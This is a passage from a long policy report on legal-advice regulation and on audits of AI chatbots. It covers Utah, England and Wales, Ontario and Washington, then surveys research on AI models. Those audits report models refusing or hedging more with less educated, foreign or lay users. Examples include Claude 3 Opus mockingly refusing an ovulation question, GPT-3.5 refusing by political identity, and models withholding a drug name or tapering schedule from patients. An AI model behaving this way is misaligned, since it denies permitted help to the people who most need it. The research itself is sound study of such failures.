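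One reason is that providers had delivered half of the 76,216 services by the end of December 2022, when ChatGPT was a month old. Another is the design of the sandbox. Some companies told its leaders that they had stayed out because they could have used their model only in Utah. A company with users in 50 states gains little from permission in one, particularly if it has to report data, pay fees and wait for approval. It can instead offer its chatbot everywhere as a source of general information and rely on a disclaimer. The companies whose products reach the most people therefore had little reason to join the program, which might have measured those products' effects.

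The finding about nonprofits carries over to AI better, because it depends on the rules and not on the technology. Charities that already worked with poor people took part when Utah let people who are not lawyers give legal advice, but not when Arizona let investors own law firms. A charity needs the same permission to give advice whether it wants to offer tenants or debtors a chatbot or train its counselors. Lifting UPL rules for supervised nonprofits would be a modest first step for a state that is cautious about AI. It would also be the opposite of the original S7263, which would have made such organizations liable for their chatbots' advice. The evidence for benefits is still thin, since it comes from a few small organizations and there is no published measurement of how their clients fared.

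An AI service could also be easier to check than a human one, because a chatbot can keep the whole conversation, while a lawyer's spoken advice usually leaves no full record. A regulator could request a random sample of conversations with the names removed, have experienced lawyers grade the answers, and follow up with some of the users to learn how their cases turned out. If 1,000 sampled conversations contained 12 harmful answers, the regulator could directly estimate the rate of harmful answers at about 1.2 percent, without waiting for complaints. The regulator could also use the sample to check whether poorer users or those who write in Spanish get worse answers, which neither Utah's nor Arizona's complaint file could show.

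## Long-run evidence from England and Wales, Ontario and Washington State

Utah has tested unlicensed legal advice for only a few years and on a small scale. In England and Wales, people who are not lawyers have long been free to give most kinds of legal advice. A neighbor, charity, company or chatbot may tell a tenant which defenses to raise, and may charge for the advice. England and Wales are therefore the closest existing test of permitting what American UPL rules prohibit.

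### What the law reserves

The *Legal Services Act 2007* lists six "reserved" activities that only authorized people and firms may carry out: speaking for someone in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, some probate work, the work of notaries, and administering oaths. An unlicensed adviser can therefore explain the tenant's position and suggest what to write, but generally can't run the case or address the judge. A few subjects have their own rules. Immigration advice, for example, has required registration or a legal qualification since Parliament created a separate system for it in 1999.

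Earlier laws already regulated all six activities on the list, according to the official notes to the Act. Nobody designed the list around the risk to clients. In probate, for example, applying for authority over a dead person's estate is reserved, but collecting and distributing the money is not, although an adviser can do far more damage with the money. Solicitors, the lawyers most people in England deal with, must also follow professional rules in everything they do, so a solicitor and another adviser can give a tenant identical advice under quite different rules.

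The Act's main changes were to allow outside ownership of law firms through alternative business structures (ABSs), and to create the Legal Services Board to oversee the professions' regulators and a Legal Ombudsman to handle clients' complaints. Unlicensed advice was already lawful, so comparing the years before and after 2007 tests the effects of outside ownership and new regulators. It can't show the effects of permission to give advice. Finding those requires studying the advisers themselves.

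### Prices and outside ownership

The Act's supporters hoped that investors would build large, efficient firms with lower prices. Natalie Byrom's chapter in *The Comparative Lens* (Engstrom and Engstrom, 2025) describes plans for supermarkets to own law firms and for insurers to sell car insurance and accident claims together. Cheaper services were supposed to reach rural areas and people who had trouble traveling.

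The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, was disappointed with the result. Its *Legal services market study* (2016) cited an estimate of about 700 ABSs, which accounted for 11 percent of solicitor firms' turnover. Many had become ABSs to promote a non-lawyer and otherwise worked much as before. Only 17 percent of providers published their prices online, and only 22 percent of individual clients compared providers. The middle half of quotes for the same simple will ran from about £110 to £200, and for the same complex divorce from £1,260 to £3,000.

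Regulators then made firms publish prices for common services. The CMA's *Review of the legal services market study in England and Wales* (2020) found that the share of firms showing prices online rose from 11 percent in 2017 to 73 percent in 2020. But the spread of prices did not change significantly, and only 6 percent of recent clients had first learned the price from a firm's website. The rules were less than two years old, so these results are early. Even if the rules work, they will mostly help people who can pay something, because a tenant with £50 can afford neither a solicitor who charges £600 nor one who charges £900.

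### Who gives unlicensed advice

Paid unlicensed advisers have taken a small part of the market. Estimates the CMA collected in 2020 ranged from 1 to 5.5 percent of cases, though the share was 13 percent for divorce in one study. Later research for the Legal Services Board put the figure at up to 9 percent of the consumer market.

The CMA gave two reasons for the unlicensed sector's small size. Clients treat titles such as "solicitor" as a sign of quality, often without knowing what protection the title brings, and an unlicensed firm can't offer a complete service if one step is reserved. A third reason is probably that unlicensed advisers, even where the law permits them, still charge more than a person on welfare benefits can afford. A chatbot largely removes that cost, so the small size of the human sector is a poor guide to how many people would use AI.

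Regulated lawyers made up only about a third of the sources of help people named in the 2020 national legal needs survey. The others included providers of free advice such as Citizens Advice (a charity with offices across the country), local councils, trade unions and law centers. LETR's *The unregulated sector*, part of a review of legal training, found that reliance on unregulated providers was highest among some of the most vulnerable people, at over 76 percent for mental health problems, 72 percent for homelessness and 65 percent for domestic violence.

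These figures are the strongest evidence from England that permitting advice helps people who can't pay. A Citizens Advice volunteer can tell a tenant that a particular eviction notice is invalid and explain what to do about it. Utah's waivers, which attracted charities, also suggested that permitting advice helps such people, but England has relied on advisers like these nationally for decades.

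### Whether unmet need fell

The main measure is a survey that the Legal Services Board runs with the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body. For the latest round, YouGov collected 17,668 responses online and another 500 offline between October and December 2023, according to the Legal Services Board's *Online survey of individuals’ handling of legal issues in England and Wales*. The offline group was mainly people over 65 who seldom or never used the internet. Sixty-six percent of respondents said they had experienced at least one of 34 kinds of legal issue in the previous four years.

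The survey asks people with a contentious problem, such as a dispute with a landlord, whether they needed support and whether they got enough. The comparison below uses the published results for 2023 and the changes since 2019 from the Law Society's *Find out what your clients need*.

| People with a contentious problem | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had no legal need | 47% | 49% |
| Had a need that was met | 22% | 19% |
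| Had a need that was not met | 31% | 32% |
| Unmet needs as a share of all needs | 58% | 63% |

The bottom row is the one to compare with other measures of the justice gap, and it is much worse than the headline figure of 32 percent. The Legal Services Board describes the 32 percent as a share of people with a legal need, but the three groups add up to 100 percent only if it is a share of everyone with a contentious problem. The board gave Parliament a draft figure of 36 percent in March 2024, then withdrew it that May after YouGov found a problem. Even 63 percent is not comparable with the American figure of 92 percent, which counts people who never wanted a lawyer's help.

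Unmet need was more common among people with household incomes below £32,000, those in the most deprived areas and those whose disabilities greatly limited their daily lives. Although people were free to give advice, the most common reason for going without professional help was being unable to find anyone able or willing to give it.

Nobody can reliably measure how the use of professional legal help has changed since before the Act. Legal Futures' *High level of consumer satisfaction with legal services providers, says research* reported that in an early survey of 4,017 people for the Legal Services Board, 44 percent took professional advice when they had a legal need. The Legal Services Board (2016) later found that people sought formal advice for 35 percent of problems, and in 2023, 52 percent of people with an issue received professional help. These surveys used different lists of problems,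 and some counted people while others counted problems, so both the fall from 44 to 35 percent and the later rise to 52 percent may be artifacts of the method.

### The 2013 legal aid cuts

The government also cut legal aid soon after the first ABSs opened in 2011. In April 2013, the Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 removed public funding from most family, debt, employment and welfare benefits cases. Central government spending on civil legal advice and representation has since fallen by a third, according to Byrom. More people went to court without a lawyer, and private firms moved further toward business clients.

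The cuts and the reform probably had opposite effects on unmet need. A rise in unmet need after 2013 would not prove that outside ownership failed, because need might have risen further without it. But the market clearly did not replace the lost money. A firm owned by a supermarket has no more reason than a firm owned by solicitors to take a benefits appeal from someone who can't pay.

Differences between types of problem fit this explanation. In 2023 unmet need was highest for family problems, at 40 percent, and lowest for injuries, at 27 percent. Most family cases lost legal aid in 2013, while injured people can often pay a lawyer out of their compensation. But family and injury cases differ in many other ways, and there are no comparable figures from before the cuts. A better test would track unmet need for problems that lost funding in 2013 and for similar problems that never had it.

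The state also tried to provide automated help. In 2016 a senior judge, Lord Justice Briggs, proposed an online court with a first stage where people would answer questions about their problem, get help understanding it and be directed to advice. Briggs considered this stage the most important because the court would be too hard to navigate without it. Byrom found that by January 2019 official plans no longer included it. By 2023 the wider program had spent about 90 percent of its £1.3 billion budget and finished 24 of its 44 projects. A free public tool would have been most valuable to people who could not pay for a private one.

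### The quality of unlicensed work

England has a direct comparison of licensed and unlicensed work, which Utah largely lacks. In 2011 the Legal Services Board and other bodies had ordinary customers obtain wills, which are not reserved to licensed lawyers. The sample of 101 included wills from solicitors, specialist will-writing companies, banks and do-it-yourself kits. A solicitor and a specialist will writer assessed each will against the customer's circumstances, and three more assessors settled any disagreement.

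| Who wrote the will | Wills assessed | Legally invalid | Did not meet the client's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitors | 41 | 1 | 9 |
| Specialist will writers | 24 | 2 | 5 |

About a fifth of the wills in each group did not meet the client's needs. The study found no significant difference between solicitors and will writers, but a sample this small could easily miss one. Two percent of solicitors' wills were invalid, compared with 8 percent of will writers' wills, a gap that would matter a great deal if it held across thousands of clients. Wills that people completed themselves were generally worse than either, so someone who would otherwise have used a kit could still be better off with an unlicensed will writer.

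The test also suggests that complaints miss most bad work. The CMA found very few complaints to consumer bodies about any kind of legal provider, yet assessors judged that 14 of these 65 professionally written wills did not do what the client needed. That proportion is not a rate of harm, because not all inadequate wills lead to a loss and some are better than no will.

In 2013 the Legal Services Board recommended making will-writing a reserved activity, and the government refused. The refusal was reasonable on the evidence of the 101 wills, because requiring a license would have removed cheaper providers without much assurance of better wills.

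A professional title did not guarantee competent immigration advice. Researchers interviewed 123 asylum seekers, and an independent barrister reviewed 35 of their case files. Some of the solicitors had poor or outdated knowledge, and some could not gather and present the evidence for an appeal. The CMA thought the 1999 rules had probably improved the work of advisers who were not lawyers, but it had no data from before the rules to confirm this.

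Clients' opinions are harder to use. In a 2015 survey, clients were satisfied with the overall service for 86 percent of issues handled by authorized providers and 89 percent of those handled by paid unauthorized providers. In the 2019 survey, 90 percent were satisfied with solicitors and 20 percent with "unregulated providers," a category that covered only business and human resources consultancies, which 64 people had used. The 20 percent figure is therefore not evidence about will writers, charities or chatbots.

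Clients of unlicensed advisers lack an easy remedy. They can't take a complaint to the Legal Ombudsman and must rely on general consumer law, which may mean going to court. Many don't realize this. In the 2019 survey, 35 percent of people with a main adviser neither knew nor checked whether the adviser was regulated. The CMA proposed requiring unauthorized providers to join a public register and offer redress. This would keep cheap advice available while moving some of the cost of mistakes from the client to the adviser. However, the government had not acted on the CMA's earlier call to review the whole system.

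### The collapses of Axiom Ince and SSB Group

Two of the worst recent failures were at fully licensed firms. In October 2023 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) closed Axiom Ince after more than £60 million of clients' money went missing. The Sheffield firm SSB Group collapsed in January 2024 with debts of about £200 million. It had brought large numbers of "no win, no fee" claims for homeowners with faulty wall insulation. When claims failed, many of these clients received bills for their opponents' costs, which they had understood insurance would cover.

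Neither failure involved unlicensed advice. Solicitors held clients' money and ran court cases long before 2007, and the law still allows only authorized people to conduct litigation.

The case against outside ownership is somewhat stronger. Ince had been part of a company listed on the stock market, which the old rules would not have allowed. That company's failure let a smaller firm, Axiom, buy the business in 2023, allegedly with clients' money. But a solicitor controlled Axiom, and a solicitor could have misused clients' money under the old rules too. SSB relied heavily on loans from companies that finance lawsuits, but law firms could also borrow before the Act. Investors' money can make a firm grow faster and its failure larger, but it may not be why nobody intervened.

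Weak supervision is the better explanation for how long the problems lasted. Independent reviews for the Legal Services Board, published in 2024 and 2025, criticized the SRA's handling of both firms and found that it had missed opportunities to act. A license protects clients much less if the regulator does not follow up warnings about license holders. Still, Axiom Ince's clients could apply to a compensation fund that the profession pays for, while customers of an unlicensed adviser cannot.

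Axiom Ince is weak evidence about AI, because an advice chatbot that holds no money can't lose it. SSB is a closer comparison, because it repeated the same kind of claim for thousands of people. Byrom cites researchers' concern that advice technology can similarly harm more people, and faster, than one dishonest adviser. A chatbot that misunderstood a rule about eviction notices could mislead every tenant who asked about it until somebody noticed the error.

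### Garfield.Law and consumer chatbots

In 2025 the SRA authorized Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services mainly through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software reads the invoice, writes to the debtor and prepares the documents for the small claims court. Prices began at £2 for a polite reminder. Clients must approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work. The software may not propose case law because the risk that it would make up cases is high.

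Garfield.Law needed authorization because it takes formal steps in lawsuits. A general chatbot that only gives advice does not need authorization, even if its advice is poor. The approval therefore shows that a regulator can license an AI firm on sensible conditions, but does not show that the regulator can control the assistants most people use.

The new service also helps small businesses that are owed money, but not the people they sue. A plumber who could not afford to chase a £900 invoice can now do so. The customer may be unable to pay or may dispute the work, and has no equivalent licensed service. American UPL rules might also lead a chatbot to refuse to tell the defendant which defense applies, whereas English law allows it to answer and so does not add to the imbalance.

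One in six people with a legal problem already turn to AI for advice, according to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, and many of them also look for help elsewhere. That is a larger share than any survey has found for paid unlicensed advisers overall, though the surveys asked different questions.

In June 2026 the Legal Services Board welcomed this use in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, but warned that basic protections were missing. A review for the board found almost no standards written for consumer legal AI, and 58 percent of the existing standards were unenforceable guidance. The standards were weakest on recognizing vulnerable users, directing them to a specialist and giving them a way to complain. In a survey of 1,000 adults, 64 percent expected AI to make legal services more affordable, but people also wanted guaranteed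 accuracy, human oversight and redress for harm.

The board has not proposed banning AI advice. It joined the government's AI Growth Lab, where companies can test legal products under supervision before selling them. Like Utah's sandbox, the lab may attract few makers of general chatbots, since they can already offer legal advice in England without the lab's permission. A duty to provide redress would reach these companies more effectively.

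### Licensed paralegals in Ontario

The Canadian province of Ontario has taken a middle course between England's open market and the American monopoly. Since 2007, it has licensed paralegals, who have less training than lawyers, to do a limited range of legal work. They can advise and represent clients on their own in small claims court, in traffic and other minor offense cases, and before tribunals such as the Landlord and Tenant Board.

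Before Ontario licensed paralegals, unlicensed agents had handled traffic tickets and tribunal cases there for years. The new law required them to qualify, carry insurance and answer to a regulator. Existing agents could apply for a license based on their experience, while newcomers took a college course and an exam. The province now has roughly 10,000 licensed paralegals. Their fees are modest compared with lawyers', according to National Magazine's *Should lawyers have a monopoly*.

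Many people worried when the government chose the Law Society to regulate paralegals, because it had previously governed only lawyers and might use the power to shut out competitors. But Slaw's *The Bencher from Amazon* (2018) describes lawyers and paralegals sitting together on the panels that judge professional misconduct in both groups. David Morris, whom the province appointed to review the first five years, judged the system a success in 2012. Lawyers did try to protect their most valuable work, however. Many opposed a 2017 government review's recommendation that paralegals handle some family law, and the Law Society did not approve a limited family license until 2022.

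Paralegals serve people on both sides of a dispute, provided they can pay something. A landlord who files several eviction cases a year is a better customer than a tenant who faces one and is already behind on the rent. Lower fees help tenants who have some savings, but they can also make it cheaper to evict those who have none. Free legal clinics, which Ontario funds separately, matter more to the poorest tenants than paralegals do.

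### Legal technicians in Washington State

Washington's Supreme Court created a similar license in 2012 for Limited License Legal Technicians. The technicians could advise clients and prepare documents in family law, where many people go to court without a lawyer, and the first of them qualified in 2015. In June 2020 the court voted to close the program to new entrants, citing its cost and the small number of interested people. By then, fewer than 50 technicians held a license. Those already in training had until 2022 to finish, and everyone who qualified could keep practicing.

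Harm to clients was not among the court's reasons. In a 2017 evaluation, Thomas Clarke and Rebecca Sandefur assessed the technicians' work favorably and found that clients valued it. Most clients could not afford a lawyer's full fee but could pay a lower one. Clarke and Sandefur also warned that the program needed many more technicians before their license fees could support it.

The entry requirements made that unlikely. At first, candidates needed 3,000 hours of work under a lawyer's supervision, college-level legal studies, extra courses in family law and several exams. They could then work in only one field and, until 2019, could not negotiate for clients or help them during hearings. Someone willing to study for years might prefer to become a lawyer. Ontario required less training and let paralegals offer a full service in several fields, so they could earn a living from the work.

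The size of each profession then affected whether it could grow. Thousands of Ontario paralegals shared the cost of their regulation, and colleges had enough students to run courses for them. In Washington a few dozen technicians could not cover the program's costs, so the state bar had to subsidize a new competitor, and few clients had ever heard of the license. Leland's warning that a profession may set its standards too high applies here, since good training does not help clients if people never qualify as technicians.

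A license for legal AI could fail in the same way if it covered only one field of law in one state and its fee, like Utah's, was the same for a charity as for a large company.

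## Tests of whether AI models treat users differently

Apart from New York's age limit, the restrictions described so far are worded the same for every user. A model trained to refuse can still treat users differently, because its answers depend on everything in the conversation, including clues about who is asking. If a chatbot hedges more with a tenant who writes poor English than with one who writes like a lawyer, the first tenant gets less help under the same rule.

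Researchers test for such differences with audits, in which they ask a model the same question many times and change only what it is told about the user or could infer. Some audits state the user's traits, usually in a short biography before the question. Others let the model infer them from dialect, spelling or an earlier conversation. A stated biography makes it easier to identify the cause of any difference, but real users rarely volunteer details such as their education. Indirect clues are more realistic but harder to control, since a badly written question may also contain less information.

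### Claude 3 Opus and less educated users

Much of the later work builds on *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested three models that companies have since replaced: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, first without a user biography and then with one.

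The researchers invented most of the biographies with the help of a language model. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, from a Russian village, writes in broken English about fishing and old cars. To compare highly educated users from different countries, they adapted PhD students' real biographies from university websites.

Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61 percent when the question came with no biography. Neither low education nor being foreign had this effect alone, as Claude refused 3.01 percent of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77 percent from highly educated foreigners. Of the three models, only Claude showed this pattern. GPT-4 refused at most 0.2 percent of questions from any group, and Llama 3 refused at most 2 percent.

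Some of Claude's refusals protected nobody. For example, when a less educated user asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude told them to see a doctor and suggested talking about village life instead. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of those to less educated users and under 1 percent of those to highly educated users.

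Accuracy also fell. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly when only the user's education and country varied. Refusals did not count as correct.

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
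| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

On the misconception questions, Claude's score fell from 78.2 percent with no biography to 66.2 percent for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's score hardly changed in this comparison, but with a different set of biographies it fell two to three points on science for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Llama 3 did almost as badly for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian, which suggests that adding a biography lowered its score regardless of whom the biography described.

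The test was very different from how people normally use chatbots, because the models were instructed to pick from listed answers and no real legal or medical problems were involved. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the invented biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Claude sometimes replied in the same broken English as the biography, so part of the effect may be role-play.

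### GPT-3.5 and stated identity

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) studied refusals by sending more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. In each conversation, an invented user introduced themselves and then made a request that the model refused only some of the time, such as asking how people cheat on tests. GPT-3.5 refused younger, female and Asian-American users more often.

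This part of the result is weak, however. Two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates, so the wording of the introductions may explain some of the gaps between groups. Honest users also lose little when a model won't explain how to cheat.

The evidence of political differences is stronger. GPT-3.5 refused 76 percent of requests for conservative arguments when the user seemed liberal and 44 percent when the user seemed conservative. For liberal arguments, it refused 40 percent of requests from users who seemed liberal and 68 percent from those who seemed conservative. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of most other teams. Training can evidently produce distinctions that nobody intended, since no developer would have written a rule about football fans.

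### Benchmarks for over-refusal

These audits compare how models treat different users but don't measure how often models refuse harmless requests in general. Over-refusal benchmarks do that, using harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Two common ones are XSTest, with 250 handwritten questions, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 generated by software. Because the questions are chosen to provoke refusals, the scores are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user meets a refusal.

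Words about identity can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless prompt. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 8B responded to the statement "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by declining to say anything that might seem discriminatory. After adjusting for how toxic the test sentences about each group were, the audit found that refusal rates differed between groups by up to 1.16 percentage points in that model and 2.16 in Teuken, another small model.

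Models that take spoken requests may refuse more often. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested them on audio requests that seem harmful but are not, and Gemini 2.5 refused 66 percent. Adding a written description of the background reduced refusals in every model. If these refusals carry over to everyday questions, they would hurt people who speak to an assistant because they find reading or typing difficult.

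AI models now almost never refuse plain medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions to four commercial models in nine languages and counted a response as a refusal only if the model declined and gave no useful information. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 8 of 400 questions in Zulu (2 percent) and 6 of 400 in Swahili (1.5 percent). The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent across all languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

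### Dialect, fluency and income in newer audits

None of the later audits repeats the 2024 test exactly, but they suggest that the gaps persist in a less visible form. Models now rarely refuse ordinary questions, but the content of their answers still varies with the user.

Models may refuse a group of users more or less often depending on whether the users state their identity or signal it through dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open models on completing sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. When the researchers instead wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore, refusals fell almost to zero, and the completions were slightly closer to Wikipedia's text but more negative in tone. The researchers wrote the dialect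 themselves, so real speakers might get different results, but the study is evidence against the idea that models refuse anyone who doesn't write standard English.

Kearney, Binns and Gal used more natural clues in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025). They took 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with chatbots and added a yes-or-no question or a request for a salary figure to the end of each. The facts in the question were the same for everyone, but Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave significantly different answers to different groups, on more than half of the questions in some subjects.

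No group did worse on every measure. Both models were more likely to tell most non-White groups to seek medical attention than White users with the same symptoms, but less likely to tell older people to do so. Qwen3's legal answers favored Black users slightly more than White users. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, although the rules did not depend on sex. These mistakes would mainly hurt poorer women, who are the ones who need the benefits. Most of the average differences were small. The researchers had also picked the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, where a slight clue is most likely to change the answer.

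Fluency has a more consistent effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests into English at different levels of skill and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Better requests got better answers, but the effect was modest. Each one-point improvement on a four-point scale for a feature such as vocabulary or organization raised the answer's quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. The models mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but poor organization and thin content carried over. A human helper would also struggle with a disorganized request, so the effect puts less fluent users at a disadvantage but is not necessarily prejudice against them.

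*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that models understood Spanish and Italian text better than English, and did consistently worse in Greek and Japanese. A Spanish-speaking tenant may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than one whose language uses a non-Latin script.

Income matters most for comparing people who can and can't pay a professional, but it is among the least tested traits. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a patient's social and economic position changed how often models recommended urgent care or mental health services. It lists income and social position among the traits its own audit should vary next. Education and fluency are rough substitutes for income, because some graduate students have little money and some prosperous builders write badly.

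### Medical answers for patients and doctors

Flathers and colleagues ran one of the largest audits of current models. They wrote each of 19 mental health cases in three versions, as told by a clinician, a family member and the patient, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. The models advised consulting a professional in 95 percent of answers to patients and families and 66 percent of answers to clinicians. This difference is mostly reasonable, since clinicians are already professionals.

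The findings on binge-eating disorder are more troubling. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug US regulators have approved for it. When users simply asked what the models would recommend, the models named the drug 92 percent of the time to clinicians, 36 percent to family members and 18 percent to patients. Twenty-five of the 41 models recommended it every time to the clinician and never to the patient, though each model answered each version of the question only three times.

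Missing diagnoses do not seem to explain the gap, although the clinicians' versions always named the diagnosis and the patients' often did not. When patients asked specifically about medication, the models recommended the same drug in 79 percent of answers. The models could evidently connect the patient's description with the treatment, but they usually left the treatment out unless the patient asked about medication.

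*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tried to measure the harm such omissions could do. The benchmark has 60 cases in which good medical advice conflicts with a model's usual caution. In one, a patient has ten days of an anxiety drug left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly could cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 warned the patient of the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, but refused all five times to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it gave a schedule every time, while warning that ten days was too short to be safe.

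Gringras, a physician, listed the steps that a good answer to each case should include and marked those likely to trigger a model's caution. Across five models, answers to patients covered 68.9 percent of the marked steps, and answers to doctors covered 82.0 percent. For the other steps, the rates were nearly the same, at 71.2 and 72.9 percent. The answers to patients were therefore worse mainly because they left out more of the steps that the models are trained to treat as risky.

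The size of the effect is uncertain. The step-by-step comparison used eight pairs of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers, including its own. By those scores, it had the largest gap of any model, 0.65 points on a four-point scale of harm from omission, but scoring by an independent model put its gap at 0.06. The independent scores still showed an average gap of 0.22 across the five models, mostly because of Llama 4. With two further judges, the average gap was small enough to be due to chance. The doctors' versions also imply that someone will supervise the patient, which is a legitimate reason for a model to say more.

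### Legal answers for free and paying users

Newer models have become less restrictive on legal questions. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 court decisions on the unauthorized practice of law into conversations with 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. The conversations covered immigration, bankruptcy, foreclosure, injuries and family law. The models gave what the courts had treated as legal advice in 58.4 percent of 26,910 responses, with rates ranging from 20.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5 percent for DeepSeek R1. Under the study's strict standard, even providing a template for a court filing could count as advice.

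Newer models were significantly more likely to give advice. They also seemed less likely to refer users to a lawyer, but that trend could be due to chance. Overall, 81 percent of responses included a referral, so responses often combined hedging with substantive help.

The study compared what free and paying customers get, though it did not vary the user's identity. In July 2026, Anthropic's default model for free users was Claude Haiku 4.5 and its best model for paying users was Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's rate of giving legal advice was 35.6 percentage points higher. Anthropic's published principles for its models had discouraged specific legal advice until January 2026, after Haiku 4.5's release and before Fable 5's. This change may not fully explain the gap, because the models also differ in other ways, such as size. A tenant who could not pay for a subscription got the more guarded model,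 but could have switched to a free chatbot from OpenAI, whose models had the highest average rate of giving advice.

More advice is not necessarily better. Four attorneys each read ten of the conversations and found that the models often failed to ask for essential facts. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, the models suggested legal maneuvers such as bankruptcy without asking whether the homeowners could afford to keep the house. An immigration lawyer worried that a chatbot was collecting details of visa violations with no duty to keep them confidential. The attorneys did not compare the advice with what such people would have managed alone, so the reviews show that it fell short of a lawyer's but not that it was worse than no advice.

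### The advantage of professional vocabulary

People who know how professionals talk can often get past a vague answer without trying to defeat any safeguard. A patient who knows a drug exists for binge eating can ask about medication, and will usually hear about it. Someone who knows tenancy law differs between states will mention their state, and 21 of the 23 models in Escher and colleagues' audit gave more legal advice when the user named one.

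This knowledge comes from education, office work, or friends and relatives who are nurses or lawyers. Like the beginners in Stanford's interviews, the people who most need help get the least from a model that holds back until the user asks the right question. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical models chose the right answer less often when patients' own ways of speaking replaced clinical language in multiple-choice cases.

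Professional language doesn't always get users better answers than plain language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) found that mentioning a legal job made some small open models refuse harmless requests 2 to 20 times as often. In a test on English versions of Swiss criminal judgments, Llama 3.1 8B refused to extract information from 18.8 percent of passages by default and 69.0 percent when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing in either case. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) found that leading questions about treatments made models' answers less consistent, and that the effect was no larger in plain language than in technical language.

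A developer could reduce the advantage by having the model mention the main options to everyone. Giving full answers only to verified professionals would make the advantage a formal policy.

### Protection or discrimination

Treating users differently can be right. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), judges rated health advice from AI models about 5 out of 7 for safety when they knew nothing about the user, but about 4 when they knew that the user was moderately vulnerable. For example, lisdexamfetamine suits binge-eating disorder but carries serious risks for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder. A clinician asking about the drug has probably ruled those conditions out, but a patient who describes losing control over food could have one of them instead. *IatroBench* itself includes six cases in which caution is correct, such as a request for an insulin dose from someone who leaves out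 a number needed to calculate it.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that evaluators can wrongly judge withholding guidance to be safe, and that a user's professional status then determines whether their need for it counts. A referral protects a patient who can follow it, but it amounts to a refusal for someone who has already said that no doctor will see them.

An audit could separate the two explanations by changing one fact that affects the risk and another that does not. For tenants, these might be a subsidized lease like Denise's and a few spelling mistakes. A protective model would be more careful when the lease was subsidized and ignore the spelling. If it hedged because of the spelling, it would fail Rosa without reliably protecting Denise, whose messages may contain no mistakes. By this standard, refusing to tell a villager when ovulation occurs was discrimination,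 because a village upbringing does not make the answer dangerous. The gap over lisdexamfetamine is harder to classify because the patient's version lacks information relevant to safety. A model that asked about vomiting, fasting and past manic episodes before discussing the drug would protect the patient better than one that never mentioned the drug.

Even a well-designed audit compares only the answers users receive, not how the users fare afterward. To test whether vaguer answers are safer for less educated users, researchers could randomly assign some of them a cautious assistant and others a frank one. The cautious group should do better if vaguer answers are safer, and if it does worse, the caution is hurting them.

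## Trials that give people AI help

The best evidence on whether people do better with an AI's advice comes from randomized trials that give an AI assistant to some participants and not others. The group without the assistant shows how people do with their other options, so the difference between the groups is a rough measure of how much a ban would hurt or help such people.

### Medical decisions with and without a chatbot

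*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean and colleagues (2026), reports the trial that most supports caution. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine.

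*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which language models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9 percent of medical scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, while people without a chatbot did so in 47 percent. The two groups of people were about equally good at choosing where to seek care.

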